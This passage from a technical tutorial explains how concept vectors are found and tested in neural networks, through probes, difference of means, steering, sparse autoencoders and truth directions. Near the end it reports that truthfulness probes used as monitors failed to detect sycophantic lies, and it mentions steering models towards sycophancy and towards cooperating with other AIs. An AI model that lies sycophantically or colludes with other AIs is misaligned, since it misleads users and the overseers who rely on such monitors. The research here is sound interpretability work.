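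Fortunately, a simple calculation turns a filter back into a pattern. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of all the activations together, ignoring their labels. For a single filter,

$$\text{pattern} \propto \Sigma\, w,$$

where the symbol $\propto$ means "equal apart from length". If half the photographs show dogs, the dogs themselves add to the variation, and $\Sigma = S + \tfrac14 a a^{\top}$. Since $Sw = a$ for the discriminant,

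$$\Sigma w = a + \tfrac14 (a\cdot w)\,a = \left(1+\tfrac{14}{36}\right)a \approx (1.39,\ 1.39,\ 0).$$

Each entry of $\Sigma w$ is the covariance between one neuron's activity and the probe's score. The discriminant's score has no covariance with neuron 3's activity, so the entry for neuron 3 is zero.

This conversion works only as well as the probe does. If we use (1, 1, 0) as a probe and convert it the same way, we get (1.5, 5.5, 4), which wrongly gives neuron 3 a large entry. That probe's score depends heavily on brightness, so every neuron that responds to brightness varies with it. The neuroimaging paper advises checking how accurately a probe decodes before interpreting its pattern.

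Anyone with labels can find the concept's direction without a probe by computing each neuron's covariance with the label. For a concept that is either present or absent, the result is proportional to the difference of means. Converting a filter's weights into a direction is more useful to someone who already has a filter and wants to know what it responds to, or whose method of finding filters doesn't use labels.

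Covariance is a better measure here than correlation, which divides by each neuron's standard deviation and so makes noisy neurons look less involved. In the three-neuron model, a dog raises the activity of neurons 1 and 2 by the same amount, but their correlations with the dog label are 0.45 and 0.22.

The paper tested these points on simulated recordings from 64 channels in a square grid. The signal appeared in two corners, and a distractor six times as strong overlapped it in one of them. Across 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements, patterns computed from logistic regression probes had correlations of 0.96–0.99 with the true pattern. The probes' raw weights had a correlation of 0.44 without regularisation and 0.65 or 0.76 with it, depending on the type of regularisation. Correlating each channel with the label produced a pattern whose correlation with the true one was 0.87. The probes consistently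 put large weights on channels in a corner where only the distractor was active.

Neuroscientists now often make this conversion before they use a decoder to map the brain. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, which decodes choices from MEG, does so because a decoder can give weight to places with no relevant signal in order to cancel noise that those places share with others.

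### Fewer examples than neurons

So far we have assumed that $S$ is known exactly. In practice, a researcher might have a few hundred labelled texts and a residual stream with 4,096 entries. A probe can then separate its training examples perfectly, however they are labelled.

A probe can classify all its training examples correctly even when the labels have nothing to do with the neural activity. Suppose we record three neurons' responses to four photographs. With a little noise, the four activations don't all lie in one plane, so however we label them, some plane separates the points with one label from the rest. A probe could get all four right even if we labelled the photographs by whether they were taken on a Tuesday. The same holds for up to 4,097 points in 4,096 dimensions, unless the points lie in an unusual arrangement.

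Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, to detect 148 kinds of object. For each kind, they used 50 images with the object and 50 without, and every probe classified all its training images correctly. On new images, the probes averaged 81% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

When the classes can be perfectly separated, logistic regression also has no best set of weights. Once every example is on the correct side, doubling all the weights makes every correct label more probable, so the weights grow for as long as training continues. Under ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, their direction still approaches the maximum-margin direction, the one with the widest gap between the two classes. An SVM that allows no errors finds the same direction. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found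 that Adam, another popular training algorithm, gave significantly different weights. The vector can therefore depend on the training algorithm as well as on the network and the data.

Fisher's discriminant fails in a different way. With $n$ examples in two classes, the differences between the examples and their class averages span at most $n-2$ directions. Two photographs of each kind give at most two directions, so three-neuron space has at least one direction along which the sample doesn't vary within either class. The estimated $S$ then has no inverse, so the formula can't be used to compute $w$.

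The usual remedy is to regularise, which means penalising large weights or, for the discriminant, adding a number $\lambda$ to every entry on the diagonal of $S$:

$$w_\lambda = (S+\lambda I)^{-1}a,$$

where $I$ is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This treats each neuron as if it had extra independent noise of variance $\lambda$, so the covariances between neurons matter less. When $\lambda$ is very large they hardly matter, and $w_\lambda$ points along the difference of means. For the three neurons, the whole family works out as

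$$w_\lambda \propto a - \frac{4}{9+\lambda}\,b,$$

the dog pattern minus some of the brightness pattern.

| $\lambda$ | Direction | Squared discriminability | Cosine with the dog pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.56, −0.44) | 1.56 | 0.90 |
| 3 | (1, 0.67, −0.33) | 1.39 | 0.94 |
| 11 | (1, 0.80, −0.20) | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| 31 | (1, 0.90, −0.10) | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| very large | (1, 1, 0) | 0.67 | 1 |

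Any regularisation makes detection worse when $S$ is exact, as it is here, but some regularisation usually improves detection when $S$ is estimated from few examples, because the smallest variances in the estimate are often small only by chance. Researchers generally choose $\lambda$ by testing several values on examples held out from training.

Regularisation doesn't reliably make the weights easier to interpret, though some researchers hope it will, particularly the kind that pushes most weights to exactly zero. For example, the sparse filter (1, 0, 0) detects dogs fairly well, but anyone who took it for a description would wrongly conclude that dogs affect only neuron 1.

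### Patterns as concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues originally used concept activation vectors to test whether a concept influences a network's output for a class, such as zebras. For each image of that class, the test computes whether a small step along the concept's vector would raise or lower the output. The score is the share of these images for which the step would raise it. A score near 0.5 should mean that the concept has little influence.

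We can make the test fail with three neurons. Suppose the rest of the network computes its output as neuron 1 minus neuron 2. A dog raises both neurons by 1, so it doesn't change the output, and neither does a step along (1, 1, 0). But a step along the probe's weights (9, 5, −4) raises the output by 9 − 5 = 4, so we would wrongly conclude from the test that dogs raise the output in every photograph.

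Pahde and colleagues show the same failure in two dimensions and propose using the pattern instead, which for yes-or-no labels is the difference of means. They needed to know the true direction to test this in real networks, so they added the concept to images. They printed timestamps on some photographs of skin cancers, brightened some X-rays of hands, and generated cartoon birds whose species differed in a single body part. The difference between the activations on an image with and without the concept gave the true shift for that image.

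In the image classifier VGG16, the difference of means was closer to the true shift than an SVM's weights were, at all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets. The SVM separated the classes better, as the theory predicts. On the cartoon birds, where each species' defining part had to matter, the sensitivity test gave the strongest possible result in all three networks when it used the difference of means, but in only one when it used the trained probes.

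The researchers also used the vectors to stop networks relying on shortcuts. They had printed timestamps on melanoma images only, so the networks learned to associate timestamps with melanoma. They then retrained each network with a penalty on how sensitive its output was to changes in activity along the timestamp vector. In VGG16, the share of the decision that an attribution method assigned to the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the difference of means, but it stayed at 54% or higher with every trained probe.

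The results in another network, ResNet18, were more mixed. On test images that all carried timestamps, the difference of means raised accuracy from 54% to 73%, while the best probe raised it to 60%. But the difference of means also lowered accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%, while the probes kept it at 82% or more. On the hand X-rays, logistic regression did better than the difference of means.

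Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tried a similar penalty on a harder version of the problem. They trained a network to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds, but every landbird in the training images appeared on land and every waterbird on water, so the network could fit the labels using either the bird or the background. They estimated a background direction from 64 extra birds, each shown on both backgrounds, and penalised the network's dependence on it. They report that the difference of means worked better for this than the trained probes they tested.

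The three-neuron example suggests a reason. Suppose we want an output to ignore dogs, and we penalise its sensitivity along the probe's weights (9, 5, −4). An output with weights (0, 4, 5) incurs no penalty, since 0 × 9 + 4 × 5 + 5 × (−4) = 0, but it still rises by 4 whenever a dog appears.

### Steering between the two

For steering, the difference of means seems better, though the argument is less clear-cut. Adding the difference of means, (1, 1, 0), to the activation for a photograph without a dog reproduces the average effect of a dog. Adding the probe's weights also lowers neuron 3, which a dog would not do.

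However, the effect on behaviour depends on how later layers use the activation, so the best steering vector has to be found by experiment. Suppose later layers detect dogs with the discriminant (1, 5/9, −4/9). Adding a vector of length 1 then raises their score most if it points in the direction of the discriminant. The increase is 1.23, compared with 1.10 for the difference of means.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions from the family $(S+\lambda I)^{-1}a$ in three language models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They used 13 values of $\lambda$ from $0.001\tau$ to $1000\tau$, where $\tau$ is the average within-class variance per neuron (11/3 for the three neurons), and also tested the difference of means itself. The concepts were truthfulness, using true and false answers to questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark,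 and sentiment, using 2,000 restaurant and business reviews from Yelp.

They measured detection by AUROC on examples not used to compute the vectors. For truthfulness, they measured steering by how much the vector raised the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured the shift towards words like "great" and away from words like "terrible".

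A strong enough push along almost any direction will change a model's output, so the comparison needs a common scale. Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at the same side effect, defined as the average change in the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. They measured the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They set the permitted side effect to the amount produced by the difference of means at a fixed strength.

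In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best when $\lambda$ was between $\tau$ and $3\tau$, with an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, where the direction is much nearer the difference of means. When the comparison was repeated at ten layers per model with fewer values of $\lambda$, the best direction for steering was nearer the difference of means than the best direction for detection in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. The exception was truthfulness at a very early layer of Llama, where the difference of means didn't steer the model at all.

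For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$, where detection was near its best, had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. Geometry explains most of this shortfall. If a push affects behaviour only through its component along the difference of means, a vector's effect depends on its cosine with the difference of means and on how large a push the side-effect limit allows. Effects predicted this way correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 or better in every case. The cosine at the probe end is 0.90 in the three-neuron example, but it was only 0.25–0.46 in these models.

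The difference of means can steer a model even when it detects the concept poorly. This was clearest in Gemma, where it barely detected truthfulness (AUROC 0.60) or sentiment (0.63), but adding it to the activations still moved the model's answers as intended.

Intermediate directions also sometimes steered better than the difference of means. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had 27–56% more effect on new data. Much of that advantage arose because the researchers computed the vectors from up to 120 words of each review but steered after only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When they used the same texts for both, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness, intermediate directions did better at some layers, but not at the one the researchers had chosen in advance.

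The split between detection and steering looks well supported for these models and concepts, but is less certain for the probes that most researchers train. Sadeghi and Becker computed their vectors from the formula rather than training them by logistic regression. They also had fewer examples than neurons, so the low-$\lambda$ end of their family was not the true Fisher discriminant.

### When detection is the aim

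A probe's weights don't need to match the concept's direction if the probe is only used to detect whether the concept is present. A truthfulness monitor with an AUROC of 0.96 is more useful than one with 0.60, whatever direction its weights point in. Pahde and colleagues themselves recommend trained weights for such uses, including in concept bottleneck models, which score an image on a list of named concepts and then classify it from those scores alone.

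The probe's advantage depends on the nuisance staying the same. Suppose that in a new set of photographs neuron 3 falls with brightness instead of rising. Subtracting neuron 3 now adds brightness to the score. The old discriminant's squared discriminability drops from 14/9 to 196/446, or about 0.44, while that of the difference of means stays at 2/3 because it gives neuron 3 no weight.

Something similar happens in brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* reports that datasets from the same person, in the same session and doing the same task, often produce considerably different filters, while the patterns remain fairly stable. That makes the pattern the better thing to carry from one dataset to the next. Running the conversion backwards then gives a filter suited to the new data:

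$$w \propto \Sigma_{\text{new}}^{-1}\,a.$$

This requires no new labels, because $\Sigma_{\text{new}}$ is the covariance of all the new activations regardless of class. For the altered photographs, it changes the weight on neuron 3 from −4/9 to +4/9 and restores the squared discriminability to 14/9.

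## Finding concept vectors with few or no labels

Difference of means and trained probes both require labelled examples. Labelling takes time, and for some questions people can't supply the right labels. For example, a researcher who wants to know what a language model represents as true can label sentences only by what people believe.

Methods with few or no labels need some other clue to the concept. Many use variance, assuming that an important concept makes activations vary a lot. That assumption fails in the three-neuron model. If half the photographs show dogs, the total variance is 11.5, of which brightness contributes 8, noise 3 and dogs only 0.5. Among photographs with the same label, the variance is 9 along the brightness pattern (0, 1, 1) and 1 in every perpendicular direction. The first principal component of all the photographs, the direction in which they vary most, is about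 (0.03, 1, 0.97). It detects dogs with an AUROC of about 0.57, where guessing would give 0.5.

### A few labels: recursive feature machines

A recursive feature machine still needs labels, but not many. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, used as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. The method first fits a nonlinear predictor of the label, which scores a new activation by its similarity to each training example. The similarity of two activations is $e^{-D/L}$, where $D$ is the distance between them and $L$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The distance is given by

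$$D^2=u^{\top}M\,u,$$

where $u$ is one activation minus the other, and the table $M$ sets how much each direction counts. At the start all directions count equally. The next step is to compute the predictor's gradient $g_i$ at each training example, which is the direction in which the predicted label rises fastest, and to replace $M$ with the average gradient outer product:

$$M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,g_i^{\top}.$$

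Directions that affect the prediction now get more weight, and the two steps repeat. The concept vector is the top eigenvector of the final $M$, the direction along which the prediction is most sensitive on average.

Because the vector comes from a predictor's gradients, it is a filter rather than a pattern. If the predictor is linear with weights $w$, every gradient equals $w$, so the top eigenvector is $w$ up to length and sign. With enough data, the method should therefore give (9, 5, −4) for the three neurons, the same direction as the best probe. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) sets it from the correlation between the projections and the labels.

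Recursive feature machines beat simpler probes on some tests but not others. On HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting hallucinated text, the best single layer of Llama 3.1 8B gave 91.6% accuracy with a recursive feature machine and 92.8% with logistic regression. When Beaglehole and colleagues applied directions learned from question answering to hallucinations in general, the recursive feature machine reached 82.0%, against 71.0% for logistic regression.

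Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, compared linear probes with the recursive feature machine on sentences about environmental, social and governance topics from company reports and news articles. The probes were more accurate in every comparison, across four models. However, the researchers trained a second classifier to combine the probes' scores from different layers, but averaged the recursive feature machine's scores, so the way of finding the vectors may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

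### Pairs without labels: principal components

*Linear artificial tomography*, a method from *Representation Engineering* (2023), finds concept vectors by comparing pairs of activations. To find a vector for happiness, for example, a researcher puts each text into a prompt that asks how much happiness it contains and saves the activation at the last token. The researcher then pairs the activations, subtracts one from the other in each pair, and takes the first principal component of the differences. Between 5 and 128 texts are typically enough. For a behaviour such as honesty, both activations in a pair come from the same instruction and reply, one with a prompt that calls for the behaviour and the other with a reference prompt.

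For behaviours, the method reverses every other difference before applying principal component analysis (PCA), because PCA starts by subtracting the average. If every difference ran from "without the concept" to "with it", the average difference would be the concept's pattern, and subtracting it would remove that pattern from the data.

This works better when the pairs are more closely matched. Suppose we pair each dog photograph with one of the same brightness that has no dog. The differences have a variance of 4 along (1, 1, 0) and 2 in every perpendicular direction, so their first principal component is exactly the dog pattern. If the brightness difference within a pair has a variance of 1, the first component is (1, 2, 1). If we pair the photographs at random, that variance is 8, and the first component is close to the brightness pattern.

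With labels, the difference of means would converge to (1, 1, 0) in all three cases. Brightness differences cancel in an average because they are as often negative as positive, but PCA uses their squares, which don't cancel.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a model's representation of truth without telling the method what is true. They turned each yes–no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, one answering "Yes" ($x^+$) and the other "No" ($x^-$). One of the two must be true, but the method doesn't know which. They subtracted the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts, to remove the effect of the answer word itself. They then trained a linear probe, whose output $p$ is a probability, to minimise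 the average over questions of

$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0 + 0.01, two of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 0.64 + 0.81. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported the result for whichever choice did better.

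Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. In one model, UnifiedQA, a prompt that began with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of the model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the probe wasn't just detecting the answer the model was about to give.

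But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes–no property of the questions satisfies the loss, not only truth. For example, a probe has a loss of zero if it outputs 1 for $x^+$ and 0 for $x^-$ when the question has an odd number of letters, and the reverse when it doesn't. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express such a rule or that training would find it, so they also ran experiments.

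*Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* tested contrast-consistent search, PCA and k-means clustering on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When either "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to prompts about film reviews, all three methods fell to chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. PCA and k-means separated the prompts by the inserted word instead, and so did many of the 50 training runs of contrast-consistent search, which differed only in their random starting weights. In a more realistic version, the prompt gave the opinion of someone called Alice, and the methods predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

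Variance seems to explain this too. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed one term of the probe's loss at a time, using activations from Llama 2 7B. Across five datasets, average accuracy was 81–100% without the consistency term but only 60–70% without the confidence term. A probe with weights of a fixed length can produce confident outputs only if activations lie far out along its direction, so the confidence term favours directions of high variance.

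A newer version of the method finds directions in which the sum of a pair's two activations is small relative to the activations themselves. This problem has an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on random starting weights, and it is about as accurate as the original. The original can depend heavily on those weights. Its accuracy on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, had a standard deviation of 14 points between runs. The new version still can't distinguish truth from another property that flips within every pair.

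### Unlabelled activations: clusters and sparse autoencoders

*The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis* (Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne, 2025) finds concept vectors without labels or matched pairs. It subtracts the activations of randomly paired examples and uses k-means to group the differences into a chosen number of clusters, on the assumption that a difference that recurs across many pairs is probably meaningful. The cluster centres are the concept vectors. The method gives less weight to directions in which most examples have values near zero and a few have very large ones, because these directions tend to produce redundant clusters.

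Cornet and colleagues point out that the raw difference between two examples' activations is the best direction for separating them only if activations vary equally in all directions. In the three-neuron model, activations vary more in some directions than in others, and ordinary k-means with two clusters would mostly group the differences by which photograph was brighter.

In tests on real image, text and audio models, the method's vectors matched labelled attributes better than those from several kinds of sparse autoencoder on 13 of 20 tasks. But the test used labels to pick the best of 6,144 vectors for each attribute. It therefore shows that the set usually contained a good vector, but not that the vector could be found without labels.

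A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active parts. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation $\hat x$:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

In a common version, $\sigma$ sets every entry below a threshold to zero. Training minimises

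$$|x-\hat x|^2+\lambda\,|z|_0,$$

where $|z|_0$ is the number of non-zero entries and $\lambda$ sets the price of each. Each entry of $z$, called a latent or feature, has its own decoder direction, so one autoencoder supplies thousands of candidate concept vectors at once. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, connect this to the difference between filters and patterns: the encoder weights detect a feature and may partly reflect other signals, so the decoder direction is the better description of it.

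A direction lowers the loss by explaining a lot of variance with few active latents, regardless of what the direction means, so rare or faint concepts may get no latent. If an autoencoder for the three neurons had only a few latents, it would lower the loss most by representing brightness. Researchers also have to work out what each latent represents after training. They usually have a language model read the texts that activate the latent most strongly and write a short description.

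### How the methods compare: AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches on the same concepts. The concepts were 500 descriptions of latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders, and GPT-4o mini wrote texts containing each one. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which contained it. The test examples included texts that used a related word in a different sense. The researchers tested two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

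For steering, they added each vector while the model followed ordinary instructions, and a language model rated the reply from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. The averages over the four layers were:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
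| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Trained probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Principal component of paired differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Autoencoder latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Principal component of examples with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

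The difference of means was among the best detectors, with no significant difference between it, the trained probe and ReFT-r1. It also steered the model much better than the autoencoders did, but asking the model to include the concept worked far better than any vector.

Its detection score is much higher than the 0.60–0.89 that Sadeghi and Becker measured for truthfulness and sentiment. AxBench's concepts are probably easier to detect, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914 on them.

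The test put PCA at a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues formed pairs at random, so about half the pairs didn't differ in the concept. For the plain version, they used only texts that had the concept. In the three-neuron model, photographs that all show dogs vary most along exactly (0, 1, 1). But they report that including texts without the concept made no significant difference.

Much of the autoencoders' detection problem came from the latents' descriptions. When the researchers used labels to choose the latent, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the autoencoders usually contained a good detector. But these latents were no better for steering.

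Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, suggest why. Some latents respond to particular words in the input, while others make particular words more likely in the output, and few do both. Arad et al. find the second kind by amplifying a latent on a neutral prompt and measuring how much more likely its associated words become. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with a strong effect raised the average AxBench steering score from 0.293 to 0.546, compared with the published 0.322 for the difference of means. The comparison somewhat favors the autoencoder, because the filter also drops the concepts whose latents fail it, while the published score covers all 500 concepts.

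Jørgensen and Hansen instead used labels to choose latents, matching them to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts. On several of the site's forums, steering with these latents worked nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, but not as well as prompting. Prompting also scored higher on their tags than on the automatic descriptions, so some of the improvement may come from the tags being simpler concepts.

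Both replies are about steering. For detection, *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) again found that autoencoders performed much worse than the best method it tested, with an AUROC of 0.704 against 0.892 on ten AxBench concepts.

### Denoising a labelled vector with an autoencoder

An autoencoder can also remove noise from a concept vector computed from labelled data. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, pass labelled activations through an autoencoder, keep the $k$ latents whose average activity differs most between the two classes, and set the rest to zero. They then rebuild the activations, add back the autoencoder's original reconstruction error, and compute the difference of means or train a probe as usual.

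Keeping every latent would reproduce the original activations, and so the ordinary difference of means. The method therefore differs from it by removing the contributions of latents that barely differ between the classes, since those small differences are probably sampling noise. It can't remove a confound. If most of the dog photographs are bright and most of the others aren't, the brightness latents differ strongly between the classes, so the method keeps them.

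In Llama 3.1 8B, the best of four settings of $k$ raised the steering success rate of the difference of means for five of six concepts, for example from 16% to 26% for sycophancy and from 38% to 46% for cooperating with other AIs. The rate for refusal fell from 34% to 32%. With trained probes, four concepts improved and two got worse. These effects are small for a test with 50 prompts per concept, where one prompt changes the rate by two percentage points, and picking the best setting after seeing the results makes them look larger.

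### When one direction is not enough

Some concepts, such as the days of the week, need more than one direction. The simplest extension is to keep several vectors and treat the concept as the subspace they span. In a recursive feature machine, these vectors are the top few eigenvectors of $M$. Schouten and Bloem's method similarly returns a ranked list of vectors, and they used it to confirm an earlier finding that models encode a sentence's truth and its polarity (whether it is affirmative or negated) in a shared subspace.

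Using more directions doesn't always improve detection. When Hazenoot and colleagues averaged the scores from the top five eigenvectors, accuracy was lower than with the first eigenvector alone in nine of twelve model-topic pairs. An equal average gives weak directions the same weight as strong ones, so a trained combination might have done better.

Another approach replaces the single vector with a probability distribution over vectors. In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) generated 10,000 descriptions for each concept, such as "bird", half of which contained the concept. They trained a probe on each of 1,000 random subsets and fitted a Gaussian distribution to the probes' weights. They used vectors drawn from near its centre as concept vectors. They report that, when steering models towards joyful film reviews, these vectors kept the text more fluent for a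 comparable effect.

It is less clear that the distribution describes the concept. Probes trained on different samples have different weights even when there is only one correct direction, as in the three-neuron example, so the spread may just be estimation error. The researchers also assumed that the weights vary independently, but for the three-neuron discriminant with a known covariance, the errors in the weights on neurons 2 and 3 have a correlation of −0.8.

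Some concepts lie along a curve, so even a good subspace leaves out part of their structure. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations traced a smooth curve.

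Moving in a straight line between two points on a curve takes you off the curve. For example, on a circle of radius 1, the point halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which is only 0.71 from the centre. Something similar happened when the researchers moved the model's activations for a mean of 300 towards those for 700 along the difference of means. When the predictions centred on 500, their spread was much too wide. Moving the activations along the curve kept the spread much closer to the original.

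To read the mean from the activations, the researchers trained a linear probe for each of several values between 300 and 700. Neighbouring probes had similar weights, and the probe for 350 could be estimated from those for 300 and 400. But a probe that separated 300 from 350 worked less well the further along the curve it was tested. Each probe is a valid concept vector for one stretch of the curve, and fitting all the probes takes labelled activations from many points along it.

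## Testing whether a vector stands for the concept

Because these methods return a vector whether or not the network represents the concept, researchers need separate evidence that the vector corresponds to it. The usual tests, roughly from weakest to strongest, are:

| Test | What passing shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out examples | The vector separates new examples from the same source | A confound in that source may do the work |
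| Transfer to new topics and formats | The vector doesn't depend on one topic or wording | The new examples may share the confound |
| Control labels | The probe isn't simply learning an arbitrary list | The labels may still follow a rival concept |
| Comparison with simple baselines | The activations hold more than simple features of the input | Later layers may ignore it |
| Steering | Adding the vector changes behaviour as intended | Other vectors may have the same effect |
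| Ablation | Behaviour depends on activity along the vector | That activity may carry other concepts too |

### Held-out examples, transfer and control labels

Testing on held-out examples detects overfitting but not confounds. Suppose every dog photograph in a collection is bright ($s$ = 2) and every other photograph is dark ($s$ = −2). With normally distributed noise, neuron 3 alone classifies about 98% of held-out photographs correctly, although it doesn't respond to dogs. On photographs where brightness is unrelated to dogs, its accuracy drops to 50%.

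A transfer test can reveal a confound only if the confound differs between the two datasets. If the new photographs show other breeds, but still in sunshine, neuron 3 passes again. A second dataset that reverses the suspected confound is more informative. If the dog photographs were dark and all the others bright, neuron 3 would be right only 2% of the time.

Control labels check how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its ability to learn. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, credits Hewitt and Liang (2019) with showing that a flexible probe can learn a task by itself. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict it. Activations usually identify the current word, so a flexible probe can memorise the label for each word. If it does nearly as well on the arbitrary labels as on the real ones, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence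 that the vector stands for the concept. Giving each photograph its own random label would not work as this control, because no probe can predict such labels for new photographs.

### The truth direction

Truth is the best-known concept to which researchers have applied several of these tests together. Some early probes for true and false statements failed on sentences containing "not", so they had probably learned something correlated with truth rather than truth itself. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied how Meta's LLaMA 2 models represent truth, using simple, unambiguous statements. Some of their datasets contained statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger. Others contained negated versions of such statements, or two statements joined with "and" or "or".

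An obvious alternative explanation was that the models represent how probable a text is. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the truth of a statement correlated with its log-probability at 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for statements about Spanish words. For the negated versions, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country. A vector that tracked probability would therefore misclassify many negated statements. Marks and Tegmark also built a control set of 10,000 non-factual texts, each ending in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely.

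"The Geometry of Truth" used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another, to find where language models store truth. The 13-billion-parameter model had to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false. The experiment replaced the residual stream at one token and layer with its value from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". Patching affected the answer at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and just before the answer. The paper used activations from the end of the statement, since those at the city's name probably represent the city and those just before the answer already contain the answer.

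True and false statements separated clearly within each simple dataset, but not always in the same direction. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for "larger than" statements was opposite to that for "smaller than" statements, while in the 70-billion-parameter model the two directions were the same. For city statements and their negations, the directions were opposite in early layers, perpendicular in later ones, and the same in still later ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models and early layers represent something simpler than truth, such as a close association between "Beijing" and "China". This association correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. They therefore trained some probes on both kinds of statement together, which makes association a poor predictor of truth.

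Garg rechecked how well these probes transfer by comparing them with classifiers given only counts of words and letter sequences. Probes trained on the number comparisons were 97% accurate on Spanish translations, while the text-only classifier was 49% accurate. Probes trained on cities and their negations were 96–99% accurate on negated translations, while the text-only classifier was 50% accurate. Within the number datasets, however, the text-only classifier reached 97–99%, so a probe's high score there would have been very little evidence that it detected more than patterns in the text.

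Marks and Tegmark also intervened along their vectors and made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The difference-of-means vector transferred about as well as trained probes and changed the output more, which agrees with the later comparisons of detection and steering.

Later work narrowed the claim. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes findings that probes trained on one task failed on others, and that training on more than 40 datasets helped. Transfer was strong across simple logical changes to a statement but weaker on harder questions, such as those in MMLU and TriviaQA. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B and found good transfer among five types of truth. But those probes failed to detect sycophantic lies, and a probe trained on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about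 0.28 on the five types, which means it ranked most pairs of true and false statements in the wrong order. These models seem to have a fairly general direction for the truth of plain factual statements, but not one that covers every form of honesty.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer a plausible explanation of why such a direction would exist. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, they trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. The accuracy of a text so far therefore helped to predict what came next. The network first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false along a line.

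### Simple baselines

The text-only classifier is an example of what Garg calls a floor, the score that simple features of the input already allow. The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. A probe's score then becomes the share of the gap that it covers:

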